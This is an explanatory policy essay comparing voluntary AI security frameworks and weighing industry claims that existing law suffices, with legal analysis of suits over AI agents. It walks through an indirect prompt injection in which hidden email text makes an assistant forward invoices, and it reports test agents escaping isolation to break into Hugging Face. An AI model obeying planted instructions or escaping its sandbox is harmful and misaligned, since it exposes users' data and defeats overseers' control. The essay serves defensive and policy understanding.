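# Why AI companies and industry groups favor voluntary AI security frameworks

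## The four frameworks and what makes them voluntary

AI security means protecting AI systems, their data and their models from attack and misuse, and protecting other systems from attacks that pass through AI systems. Four well-known frameworks offer organizations published guidance on it, and all are voluntary because no law requires anyone to follow them. Google published its Secure AI Framework (SAIF) in June 2023. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project, began in July 2024. The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications ranks the risks in software that runs on large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. The American nonprofit MITRE maintains ATLAS, a public catalog of techniques for attacking AI systems.

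Many technology companies and their trade associations want the frameworks to stay voluntary. They argue that shared guidance, together with laws that already apply to AI, makes new AI security regulation unnecessary or at least premature. Judging that argument requires some knowledge of what the frameworks contain and who wrote them. It also helps to know the writers' views on regulation, because they don't all agree with the companies that cite them.

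### What counts as security

CoSAI's charter (2024) lists the kinds of attack at issue. Attackers may copy a model or poison its training data with examples that teach it a wrong or hidden behavior. In a prompt injection, they hide instructions in text that an AI system reads, so that the system follows those instructions. They may also use a model's answers to find out whether a particular person's record was in the training data, or to recover private details from that data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a draft vocabulary from the US standards agency NIST, sorts attacks by the stage of a system's life at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

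The charter leaves out hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), bias, misinformation, hateful content, and the writing of malware or phishing emails on request. Those topics belong to the wider question of whether a model behaves safely. A chatbot that invents a court case has made an error, but nobody attacked it. It is a security failure if the chatbot sends a customer's file to a stranger because the stranger planted an instruction in a web page it was reading.

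Organizations differ on which AI risks they treat as security risks. OWASP counts misinformation among its ten risks, and Google's guide to putting SAIF into practice includes advice on hate speech and biased output. NIST goes further in *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, accounts or other software, and NIST requested information about agents that harm security with no attacker present, because they pursue the wrong objective. Whether security frameworks already "cover" AI risk therefore depends a good deal on the framework. A company could follow all of CoSAI's guidance and do nothing about bias, because CoSAI never set out to address it.

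### Who writes a standard, and whether it binds

Discussions of AI standards often confuse who writes a standard with whether anyone has to follow it. There are voluntary and compulsory standards from both industry and government.

SAIF is voluntary and was written by a company. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a general guide to finding and managing the risks of an AI system, is also voluntary, though a government agency wrote it. Industry-written rules can be binding, as they are for American stockbrokers. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body whose members are brokerage firms, drafts those rules under the supervision of the federal securities regulator. Nearly every firm that sells securities to the public has to join, and the authority can fine or expel members that break the rules. Some people want a similar body for AI. The European Union's AI Act is binding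 and was written by government. Once its cybersecurity requirement applies, providers of high-risk AI systems will have to reach an appropriate level of protection, including against data poisoning, and authorities will be able to fine those that fall short.

A rule is binding if a public authority, or a body with legal power, can enforce it. Self-regulation, in which an industry writes and sometimes polices its own rules, can be either binding or voluntary. Brokers, for example, regulate themselves through binding rules.

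A voluntary document can also become a requirement, with no change to its text, if a legislature, a regulator or a large customer insists on it. MITRE's *A Sensible Regulatory Framework for AI Security* (2023) treats NIST's voluntary framework as a first step toward finding out where mandates might eventually be necessary. "Voluntary" describes a document's legal standing on a given date, not how good or demanding its advice is.

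### SAIF and CoSAI: guidance from the companies

Google introduced SAIF as a "conceptual framework". Its engineers took the habits they already applied to ordinary software, such as reviewing code, testing it and controlling where its components come from, and added what they knew about attacks specific to AI. The result has six elements:

1. Extend existing security protections to AI systems, and train staff to keep up.
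2. Bring AI into the organization's work of detecting and responding to attacks.
3. Automate defenses, since attackers will automate too.
4. Use the same controls across all the organization's platforms and tools.
5. Test constantly and feed the results back into the defenses.
6. Assess the risk of each AI system within the business process it serves.

The elements are general enough that few people would object to any of them. Google's *Secure AI Framework Approach*, a short guide for security and risk staff, contains the practical detail. Under the second element, an organization works out which threats matter for its uses of AI, then revises its incident plans to cover new problems, such as a model that leaks private data. Under the sixth, it builds an inventory of every AI model it uses, with a risk profile for each, and decides who is responsible for what when a model comes from an outside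 supplier. A system that helps decide on loans or medical care gets heavier protection than one that drafts marketing copy. The guide lets the organization choose its controls, on the grounds that the right ones vary with the system and its use.

An organization that ignores SAIF won't hear from Google, which has no authority over it. Organizations that adopt SAIF mostly check themselves, and Google's current SAIF site offers a risk self-assessment. The site also describes the company's work with policymakers and NIST as a contribution to "evolving regulatory frameworks". That wording doesn't suggest that Google presents SAIF as a reason to have no regulation, though the company may argue differently elsewhere.

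CoSAI grew out of SAIF. Adkins and Venables (2024) explained in *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) and founding member organizations* that an industry framework needs a forum where companies can work out how to apply it, and that Google had spent a year assembling one. CoSAI (2024) named Google, IBM, Intel, Microsoft, NVIDIA and PayPal as its founding premier sponsors. The other founders were Amazon, Anthropic, Cisco, Chainguard, Cohere, GenLab, OpenAI and Wiz. The founders include several leading developers of AI models, the largest maker of AI chips and the biggest cloud providers. A year later, the project had more than 45 partner organizations, according to CoSAI's *Coalition for Secure AI Marks First Anniversary* (2025).

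SAIF and CoSAI are formally separate. The charter let Google choose whether to contribute SAIF material, and in September 2025 Google donated some. CoSAI's *Google Donates Secure AI Framework (SAIF) Data to Coalition for Secure AI* (2025) records the donation, which included a map of AI security risks that CoSAI now maintains.

The project's legal home is OASIS Open, an international standards body. Under CoSAI's *Mission and Scope*, each sponsoring organization has one vote on a governing board, which controls strategy and budget and approves official publications. A technical steering committee advises the board and has one seat on it. Its members come from the sponsors, with some places for academic, nonprofit and government bodies. Anyone may contribute text or code without paying, but the sponsors hold nearly all the votes on what CoSAI publishes. Under OASIS Open's rules, the board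 also decides whether and when to submit work for approval as a formal standard. CoSAI's code repository lists people from Google and Cisco as chairs of the board, and people from IBM and Anthropic as chairs of the committee.

The work has four streams. The first covers the software supply chain, including ways to prove that nobody has tampered with a model since its developer trained it. The second helps defenders decide where to invest as attackers gain better AI. The third produces checklists and scorecards for managing AI security risk, and the fourth develops secure design patterns for agents.

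In July 2025, CoSAI (2025) also announced three principles for agents. Humans should govern agents and be accountable for them. Agents should be bounded and resilient, with access only to the data and tools their purpose requires. They should also be transparent and verifiable, so that investigators can reconstruct what an agent read, planned and did. CoSAI warns, for instance, against making a person approve every action, because tired reviewers approve actions without checking them properly and the safeguard becomes "security theater". It recommends keeping human review for high-risk or unusual actions and setting firm limits on everything else.

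The charter does not oblige anyone, including the sponsors, to follow such advice. Yet the July 2025 announcement ends by calling on the community to drive new standards, including "regulatory requirements specifically addressing agentic security". This is a single phrase in a blog post, and it may mean only that industry should help draft the requirements. Still, it fits poorly with the view that agents need no new requirements.

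### OWASP and MITRE: guidance from outside the companies

The other two frameworks come from organizations that do not sell AI. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a nonprofit foundation. Programmers have used its ranked lists of software flaws for years. MITRE runs US government-funded research centers. Neither is a lobby for AI companies, although people from those companies contribute to their work.

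OWASP (2026) offers its LLM list to developers, software architects and security teams, and credits hundreds of experts with writing it. For each risk it supplies an explanation, examples of attacks and countermeasures. The August 2026 edition, which SC Media summarized in an article produced with the OWASP project, ranks the risks as follows:

1. Prompt injection.
2. Sensitive information disclosure: the application reveals personal, confidential or proprietary data.
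3. Excessive agency: the system has more functions, permissions or autonomy than its job needs.
4. Supply chain risks: a model, dataset or add-on from a third party arrives already compromised.
5. Data and model poisoning.
6. Unbounded consumption: people can run the model without limit, which may knock out the service, run up large bills or let someone clone the model.
7. Misinformation: false but credible output misleads a person or another program.
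8. Hidden context exposure: outsiders extract the developer's instructions or other text meant only for the model.
9. Vector and embedding weaknesses: flaws in the searchable store of documents from which many applications feed their model.
10. Improper output handling: other software acts on what the model produces without checking it.

The order reflects expert judgment as well as data. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026), prompt injection would not make the top ten if OWASP ranked by recorded incidents alone. OWASP says security teams fight it so hard that few successful attacks reach a public database. That is plausible, but the public count cannot confirm it, since a rare problem and a well-defended one would both produce few recorded incidents. The list is best read as informed opinion about what deserves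 attention first, and OWASP has no power over a developer who disregards it. The magazine mentions regulation only as a danger to firms that leak protected data.

ATLAS describes what attackers do and leaves defenders to decide how to respond. MITRE borrowed its structure from ATT&CK, which security teams know well as MITRE's older catalog of attacks on ordinary computer networks. A tactic is an attacker's goal at one stage of an attack, such as gaining a foothold or stealing data, and a technique is a way to reach it. Mitigations are countermeasures, and case studies break documented attacks into their techniques. CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* counts 16 tactics, about 101 techniques (about 170 with sub-techniques) and 57 case studies in the May 2026 release. EC-Council, which certifies security professionals, counts 35 mitigations. Fourteen of the tactics come from ATT&CK, and the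 two new ones are gaining access to a model and preparing an attack on it.

In one case study, from 2020, Microsoft's own team of test attackers targeted an internal model that assigned cloud computing resources. They queried the model until they could build a working copy, searched the copy for inputs that it mishandled, and used those inputs to make the real model approve requests it should have refused, all without touching its code. The case studies include staged exercises like this one as well as crimes, so the 57 case studies are not all criminal attacks.

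Companies help develop ATLAS. In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) thank 16 companies, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike, JPMorganChase and Siemens, for work that added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques. Most of the 16 are banks, security firms and other users of AI rather than developers of leading models.

MITRE has been the most outspoken of the four on regulation. In 2023 it proposed that any AI regulation should require developers to meet security assurance requirements and to document evidence that a system is acceptably safe before it is deployed. It suggested that ATLAS could help regulators write certification rules. MITRE's *Assuring AI Security and Safety Through AI Regulation* (2024) then urged the incoming US administration to order that AI systems be open to audit. The same memo notes that the law prohibits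 MITRE from lobbying. A company that cites ATLAS as a reason not to regulate is at odds with MITRE, which publishes ATLAS and has asked for binding rules. These papers could still appeal to industry in part, because MITRE opposed a single AI regulator and preferred to work through existing ones, such as the Food and Drug Administration for medical software.

### One attack, seen through all four

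Suppose a company gives its staff an email assistant that can read the inbox, search shared files and send messages. An attacker sends an employee an email with an instruction, hidden in white text on a white background, to find recent invoices and forward them to an outside address. When the employee asks for a summary of new mail, the assistant reads the hidden text, treats it as a request and sends the invoices. Specialists call this an indirect prompt injection because the attacker reaches the assistant through something it reads, without using it directly.

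SAIF would have shaped the company's security program before any of this happened. Staff would have listed the assistant in the inventory as high-risk because it handles private mail, accepts text from strangers and can send messages. They would have monitored its inputs and outputs, written a plan for a leak, and had testers send it malicious emails.

CoSAI's principles apply to system design. An engineer applying them would ask why a tool for summarizing email can also send it. If the tool must send email, she might require human approval before it writes to a new outside address, and log every message it reads and every action it takes.

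The team can use the OWASP list to check that it has not overlooked a type of risk. The incident involves at least three of the top entries. Prompt injection let the attacker in, excessive agency allowed the assistant to forward files, and the result was disclosure of sensitive information. Afterward, an analyst could use ATLAS to describe the attack in terms other companies would recognize. She might classify the hidden instruction under the execution tactic, the search for invoices under collection, and the outgoing message under exfiltration.

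The advice on attacks like this one has changed. In 2023 Google compared prompt injection to SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types database commands into a web form, and suggested adapting its remedy of cleaning up the input. The comparison is limited because programmers can make a database treat a customer's text only as data, whereas a language model takes in the employee's request and the stranger's email as one stream of words. By 2026, Infosecurity Magazine reports, OWASP was advising developers to assume that attackers will eventually get past the model's defenses, and to limit what the model can do when they succeed.

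If the company had skipped all of these steps, it would not have broken any rule set by Google, CoSAI, OWASP or MITRE, because their frameworks contain no binding rules. It might still have broken the law, and much of the industry's case depends on whether it would have.

### NIST asks about agents

In January 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked the public how to secure AI agents against threats such as this attack. NIST is part of the US Department of Commerce. It develops measurements, standards and guidance, but it cannot order companies to use them. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) asked which threats are specific to agents, where existing cybersecurity methods fall short, how to measure an agent's security, and how to constrain and monitor its access. NIST said the answers would inform voluntary guidelines. In November, NIST (2026)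 released the draft vocabulary of attacks, which focuses on agents, for comment until December 18.

More than 930 organizations and individuals had replied by the March deadline, according to Cybersecurity Dive. They included TechNet, which represents technology companies, the software association BSA, the American Bankers Association and the Bank Policy Institute. Much of the feedback was practical. BSA recommended that businesses keep track of all their agents, catalog each one's permissions, verify the code behind it and watch its behavior as it runs. These recommendations are close to existing guidance from SAIF and CoSAI.

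The groups also argued against mandates, though NIST had proposed none and could not have imposed any. The two banking groups asked for guidance that was "voluntary and technology-agnostic". TechNet wanted "performance-defining guidelines" and warned against "premature, overly prescriptive, or one-size-fits-all requirements".

These phrases recur throughout the industry's case, and they combine different objections. A prescriptive rule specifies the technical measure a company must use. A performance-based rule specifies the result and leaves the method open, but it can be just as binding. To call a rule too prescriptive is therefore to object to its form, while to call it premature is to object to having it now in any form. If a law required companies to keep strangers from taking over their email assistants but let them choose how, companies could still object that it was premature, but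 not that it was too prescriptive.

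## The argument that existing law already covers AI security

Anyone who calls a rule premature should explain what protects people in the meantime. In its March 2026 reply to NIST, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology and communications firms, pointed to existing laws that apply to AI even though they weren't written for it. These include consumer protection, computer crime, nuisance and negligence law.

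CCIA devotes most of its filing to engineering and only a few sentences to this argument, so it helps to write out the steps:

1. Laws that do not mention AI already penalize poor security and false claims about security.
2. Those laws reach AI as they reach other software.
3. Legislators should pass a new law only where someone has shown a gap in the old ones.
4. Nobody has shown such a gap in AI security.

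It follows that legislators should not pass new AI security laws, at least for now. CCIA states the third premise explicitly: new laws should address only "identified, demonstrable policy gaps". It leaves the fourth mostly implicit. It claims that voluntary frameworks and consumer protection laws already provide "a baseline" for cybersecurity and for holding someone accountable for AI agents, but the argument works only if coverage is close to full, and a baseline is less than that. CCIA does not oppose all legislation, since the same filing favors a national privacy framework.

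### How voluntary guidance acquires legal force

CCIA has in mind enforcement by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency. The FTC enforces a 1938 ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it misleads customers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh. Computers are not part of either test, but in 2015 a federal appeals court let the FTC pursue the hotel group Wyndham for poor security after hackers broke into its systems three times.

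If the maker of the email assistant that forwarded invoices to a stranger had falsely promised customers that it tested the assistant against malicious email, the FTC could call the promise deceptive. If the maker had promised nothing but had let the assistant send customers' files to anyone who asked, the FTC might call that unfair.

Neither test specifies how much security is enough, but companies can turn to NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. This voluntary guide to security in general sorts the work into functions such as identifying what needs protection, detecting intruders and recovering from an attack. CCIA cites a 2016 post in which Andrea Arias, an FTC attorney, compared the framework with the agency's cases and found them consistent. A company that ignores the framework may struggle to persuade the FTC that its security was reasonable, but Arias made clear that following it does not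 determine whether a company has obeyed the law.

Something similar may happen in private lawsuits. Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026), in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, a review of the replies to NIST, expect any NIST standard for agents to become the benchmark for reasonable care in negligence cases. They think government buyers and insurers will adopt it too. If they are right, the frameworks can shape what the law requires without any legislature adopting them, which strengthens the industry's position.

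### What the law requires before anything goes wrong

The first premise holds for false claims but only partly for poor security, because the United States has no general federal law that requires every business to secure its systems.

Some businesses already have a legal duty to secure data. Federal rules require hospitals and health insurers to protect medical records, and lenders to protect customer information. California and many other states require reasonable security for personal data. These binding rules cover an AI system that handles loan files just as they cover any other program. But they protect particular kinds of data. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them has copied the model. If a developer guarded a powerful model's weights badly and a thief took them but no personal data, the developer might have broken none of these rules.

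Even where a duty exists in advance, enforcement tends to come late. Hackers broke into the genetic testing company 23andMe in 2023 and went undetected for five months, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Sues 23andMe Over 2023 Breach of Millions' DNA Data*. The breach exposed the data of nearly 7 million people. California sued under its reasonable security law, among others, but not until May 2026 (Quartz, 2026). By then the company had filed for bankruptcy and changed its name.

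The FTC's powers also have limits. It can act against practices that are merely likely to cause injury, so in principle it doesn't have to wait for a breach. But it generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice, and in 2021 the Supreme Court closed its main route to winning refunds for consumers. In 2018 an appeals court threw out an FTC order requiring LabMD, a medical laboratory, to run a reasonable security program, because it found the order too vague to enforce. That ruling is a problem for the argument that existing law already covers AI security, because the argument relies heavily on the standard of reasonableness.

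CCIA's one example of the FTC acting against an AI company also supports its argument less than it appears to, because the case had nothing to do with security. In 2025 the agency sued a firm called Air AI over its claims about earnings, business growth and refunds. The case does show that the FTC polices people who sell AI.

### When nobody breaks in

The second premise is that existing laws apply to AI as they do to other software. But much of security law and practice assumes an intruder who enters a system without permission, and an AI agent often has permission. For example, a company might tell an agent to tidy up a database, and the agent might delete the customer records. It is unclear whether this would count as a security incident, since no outsider was involved and the agent used only the access it had been given.

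According to Wallsten and Oh Lam's summary of their filings, Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that the definitions in the federal information security statute and NIST's guide to incident response do not fit cases in which an authorized agent causes harm. The statute's definition depends largely on whether someone acted without lawful authority. The problem is limited, because these definitions govern how federal agencies and security teams classify and handle incidents, and a court could still make someone pay for harm such as deleted records. But if nobody classifies the event as an incident, nobody may report it, and regulators will then have trouble finding out how often such events happen.

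Anthropic also told investors in its 2026 share prospectus that its legal liability for agents was uncertain. This is limited evidence of doubt, since companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly because investors can sue over what it leaves out. CCIA could also fairly reply that a law may clearly apply to agents even though nobody can predict who will win a given case. But the argument then loses some of its appeal, because companies can plan around a law only if they have some idea of what it will require of them.

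Another problem with comparing AI to other software is that the law has never been very strict with software vendors. Their contracts routinely limit what customers can recover, and in most states, negligence claims often fail when someone has lost only money, without injury or property damage. So even if the law treated AI exactly like other software, many victims could still recover nothing.

### Who has to prove the gap

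The third premise puts the burden of proof on whoever wants a new law, and there are good reasons for this. Legislators who act early have to guess which risks will matter, and a mistaken rule can outlast the technology it was written for. Overlapping laws cost money to follow, and small companies can least afford it. CCIA adds that some supposed AI problems are not unique to AI, in which case a law specific to AI is the wrong way to address them.

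The trouble with the argument that existing law already covers AI security is that a gap in the law usually shows up only when someone suffers a loss that the law failed to prevent or repair. That is tolerable if the first loss is a stolen mailing list, but much less so if it is a hospital network or a power grid. The economist Steven Shavell argued in 1984 that liability after the event works well when companies know more about their risks than regulators do, but badly when the harm could exceed what the company can pay or when victims are unlikely to sue. AI developers often know more about their risks than regulators do, but the other two conditions may also hold for AI.

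The burden of proof should probably vary with the cost of the proposed rule, but CCIA's premise applies the same test to every rule. A duty to report serious incidents costs little and produces the evidence CCIA wants, so it needs little proof in advance. A licensing system or a ban on certain models would need much more.

### The Hugging Face attack

The hardest case for the fourth premise came in July 2026, four months after CCIA's filing. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of experimental models, and the agents running on them were supposed to stay inside an isolated environment. Instead, with no human attacker directing them, hundreds of the agents reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

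About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). They accessed five customer datasets. Hugging Face believes they were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. In August OpenAI acknowledged that its models had bypassed the controls meant to isolate them and compromised some of Hugging Face's systems. The main facts are therefore largely undisputed, and the argument is over what they mean in law.

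State officials reacted quickly. In early August a coalition of 15 states told OpenAI to preserve its records and said the company "may have violated State and federal law" (quoted in MLex, *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials*, 2026). California opened an investigation, served a subpoena on September 30 and sued on November 16.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* brings two claims against OpenAI, one of them under the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI gave the public misleading assurances that it tested experimental models under strict control, with constant oversight, robust monitoring and environments strong enough to hold them. It also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs of escape in the weeks before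 the attack, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), the state also accuses OpenAI of failing to set up the continuous monitoring called for in its own published safety policy, the Preparedness Framework.

This claim is close to the mechanism CCIA describes. OpenAI wrote a policy that no law required, and California now wants to hold the company to it. But the deception part of the claim depends on OpenAI having made promises. A developer that had said nothing about its testing would have been harder to accuse of misleading anyone, so a company worried about such suits has a reason to promise less.

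The other claim is public nuisance, an old doctrine against interfering with rights that a whole community shares. Classic examples are blocked roads and polluted water. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the state argues OpenAI's conduct could endanger critical infrastructure, institutions and the public. Courts disagree about how broadly the doctrine applies. California's courts have used it against makers of lead paint, while Oklahoma's highest court refused in 2021 to apply it to an opioid manufacturer. How it applies to escaped software is highly uncertain.

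OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Its spokesperson told Boone that the company had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack. The reply may be a fair complaint about selective enforcement, but it is less helpful as a defense of existing law, because a problem shared by every major lab looks like a reason for a general rule.

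### What the suits could cost, and what they could change

California is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. No court has decided what would count as a violation, so the following combined totals are only illustrations. If each of about 700 agents counted as one violation, the total would be $3.5 million. If the court counted the 80 or so occasions on which, the state says, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents, the total would be $400,000. If it counted each of the roughly 17,600 actions that Headwaters Wire reports from the attack, the total would be $88 million.

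Counting misleading statements could push the figure much higher. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The other remedies may matter more. Xinhua lists court orders to stop the practices, end the nuisance, return improperly obtained money or property, and surrender profits.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, is testing computer crime law with a private suit against OpenAI. LASST sued in September under the Unfair Competition Law, arguing that OpenAI had broken California's computer crime statute, which covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer system or causes someone else's to be accessed. LASST seeks injunctions but no damages. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports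 that OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

Much of the case may depend on the word "knowingly". OpenAI says it found out about the attack afterward. LASST replies that the company knew its agents were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. LASST also has to show that it suffered its own injury, and it points to the dozens of hours its staff spent briefing people about the attack. Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, had not sued.

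To block the defense that the agents acted on their own, LASST relies on a California law that took effect in January 2026. It bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the system caused the harm autonomously. So even this attempt to apply an old statute depends on a new one written for AI. Older law had a gap, though CCIA could reasonably say that lawmaking should work this way, with legislators finding specific gaps and filling them.

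One can read all this in CCIA's favor. Within four months of an event that no legislature had planned for, public and private lawyers had found several old laws that seemed to apply. Courts can also order a company to change its future conduct as well as pay for past harm, and some plaintiffs are already seeking such orders. Florida, which had sued OpenAI in June over harm to ChatGPT's users, sought a temporary injunction in September against developing models without independent oversight. In November, four nonprofits sought an injunction against five AI companies in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026).

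A less favorable reading is that all of this came after the attack, and none of the suits has yet established whether OpenAI broke the law. The facts are still coming out. Xinhua reports that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 losses of control but had publicly disclosed only 27. The state says the company answered its subpoenas largely with material that was already public. If judges start to decide how companies may test their models, they will be making AI rules one lawsuit at a time, which would provide much less legal clarity than CCIA asks for.

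The second reading of the fourth premise seems closer to the truth. The suits make it hard to claim that AI developers operate outside the law, but they also suggest that existing law provides less for checking a company's precautions, or finding out that they have failed, than for punishing the company afterward.

### Security duties already written for AI

Some legislators have already tried to fill that gap. Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act sets accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity requirements that high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, must meet throughout their lives. These systems must resist outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must guard against data poisoning, tampered components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidential information. The article does not prescribe particular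 technical measures. Violations can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small firms.

Article 15 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU postponed it to December 2027 for most stand-alone systems and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Act also exempts most research and testing done before a system reaches the market, so Article 15 would probably not have covered OpenAI's experiment. Since August 2025, Article 55 has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect the models and the equipment they run on.

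California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that train models above a very high threshold of computing power and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must explain in it how they protect the weights of unreleased models from theft or tampering, and how they manage catastrophic risks from using models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. This partly addresses the worry that companies will promise less, because large developers are now required to publish a framework.

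SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. But the definition of a critical incident is narrow. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the attack on Hugging Face is not known to have caused either. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The first page of California's complaint against OpenAI cites the Unfair Competition Law and the public nuisance statute, but not SB 53.

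## The argument that shared standards work better than mandates

Even if existing law leaves gaps, new mandates may not be the best way to fill them. Several trade associations argued this in their March 2026 replies to NIST's questions about AI agents. TechNet (2026) gave the fullest version of the argument, and BSA and the two banking groups made parts of it.

None of the filings contains the whole argument, but it is roughly as follows. Attacks and defenses change faster than law does, and most of the people who understand them work in industry. A single shared standard spares companies from conflicting rules. Companies will follow a good standard voluntarily, so it doesn't need to be binding.

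The argument for voluntary standards depends, more than the filings suggest, on the claim that companies would meet them without being required to. Speed, expertise and consistency are good reasons to oppose prescriptive rules, which write particular techniques into law. But a legislature could accept all three and still pass a nationwide performance-based rule, drafted with industry's help, that fined companies for missing a stated result.

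### How fast the guidance changes

TechNet warns that rigid or early mandates "could freeze security approaches in place" before anyone knows which ones work best. Voluntary frameworks have changed quickly. OWASP released version 0.5 of its LLM list in May 2023, version 1.1 that October and the 2025 edition in November 2024, according to Trend Micro's *What are the OWASP Top 10 risks for LLMs?* The 2026 edition followed in August 2026. Cunningham and Dotter report that MITRE now updates ATLAS every month. The EU's AI Act became law in 2024, but its cybersecurity article will not apply to any high-risk system until December 2027.

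OWASP has also changed how it ranks the risks. Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgment. For 2026, the project collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. Steve Wilson, the project's founder, told ReversingLabs that 6,639 of these had enough detail to classify. The practitioners' vote still carries three-quarters of the weight, and the incident data carries one-quarter. The project leaders wanted the data to be able to change the rankings without letting one noisy year override the judgment of hundreds of specialists.

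Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that excessive agency rose from sixth place to third and unbounded consumption from tenth to sixth, while improper output handling fell from fifth to tenth. The practitioner vote and the incident data differed most over misinformation, which ranked near the bottom in the vote and near the top in the data. It rose from ninth to seventh overall. Prompt injection stayed first because of the vote.

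The field is more stable than these changes may suggest, because the advice has changed more than the risks have. Every entry in the 2026 list was also in the 2025 list, one of them under a narrower name, and prompt injection has come first three times running. Google first compared prompt injection to SQL injection, and Wilson said the comparison also seemed right when the list began but turned out to be false. If a legislature had required companies in 2023 to filter prompts the way they filter database inputs, they would now be paying to comply with a rule that mandates a weak defense. A law that required them to keep strangers from stealing files through an email assistant, but let them choose the method, would not have needed rewriting.

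### TechNet's comparison with aviation

TechNet appears to accept much of this, since it asks NIST for guidance that defines performance. In its letter, it suggests several results the guidance could set for agents. Agents should not use tools without authorization or have more access than a task requires. Their actions should leave an auditable record, and operators should be able to reverse those actions and respond to incidents. Developers would decide how to achieve these results. The targets could change as threats changed, "without requiring wholesale regulatory redesign". This is a good answer to the worry about speed, but it applies equally to binding and voluntary rules.

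TechNet cites aviation as its precedent. It says the sector moved from "restrictive, one-size-fits-all waivers" to rules based on an operation's complexity and safety record. It seems to mean drones, whose American operators have needed waivers for riskier flights, such as those beyond the pilot's sight. But TechNet writes that "regulators established" the new standards, and an aviation regulator can ground an operator that fails to meet them. The comparison therefore supports making rules performance-based rather than prescriptive, but not making them voluntary.

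TechNet's aviation example also follows a different order from the one it proposes for AI. Aviation regulators started with tight restrictions and loosened them as operators showed they could fly safely. Companies are already deploying AI agents, and TechNet wants legislators to hold off on rigid requirements while the field is still experimenting.

TechNet was writing to an agency that cannot issue binding rules, and it may have meant the comparison only to illustrate good guidance. If so, there is no inconsistency, but the comparison does not support TechNet's other claim, that mandates would be premature.

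A better reason for waiting is that nobody can yet measure the security of agents very well. TechNet calls evaluation one of the "most important and underdeveloped areas in agent security". The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, also describes agents as hard to evaluate in its *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026), though it treats this as a reason for rigorous guidance. If a regulator cannot tell whether an agent resists prompt injection well enough, it cannot fairly fine the developer for falling short. A court might also throw out the fine, much as one threw out the FTC's vague order against LabMD. For now, this is a serious objection to a general duty to make agents secure, but a much weaker one to a duty to keep logs or list an agent's permissions, which an inspector could check today.

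### Where the expertise is

TechNet says developers are finding many of the best safeguards through deployment, adversarial testing and real-world use. Companies do most of that work, and the replies to NIST suggest they have learned a good deal from it. Wallsten and Oh Lam, who reviewed more than 80 substantive replies, found broad agreement that indirect prompt injection is the leading threat and that a model's own defenses cannot stop it. The AI search company Perplexity, the Frontier Model Forum, and the software firms Elastic and CrowdStrike all argued for at least one safeguard outside the model that applies the same rule every time. For the email assistant, such a safeguard might refuse to send invoices to an unknown address, regardless of the model's output.

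Some organizations that don't build AI also agree. Two policy research groups, the Foundation for American Innovation and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cited attacks that get past the models' defenses more than 90 percent of the time. The community bankers' association ICBA asked NIST to treat agents as a higher-risk category of AI and to encourage "constrained deployments by default" in high-risk settings.

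Practitioners still disagree about how to secure AI agents, and a legislature would be unwise to try to settle such disputes. Cognition AI, which makes a coding agent, told NIST that agents should run in virtual machines because containers, a lighter way of separating programs, share the core of the host's operating system. Larry Maccherone, a software executive quoted by ReversingLabs, thinks the usual advice to limit an agent's powers is partly mistaken because a restricted agent is less able to find and fix its own security flaws.

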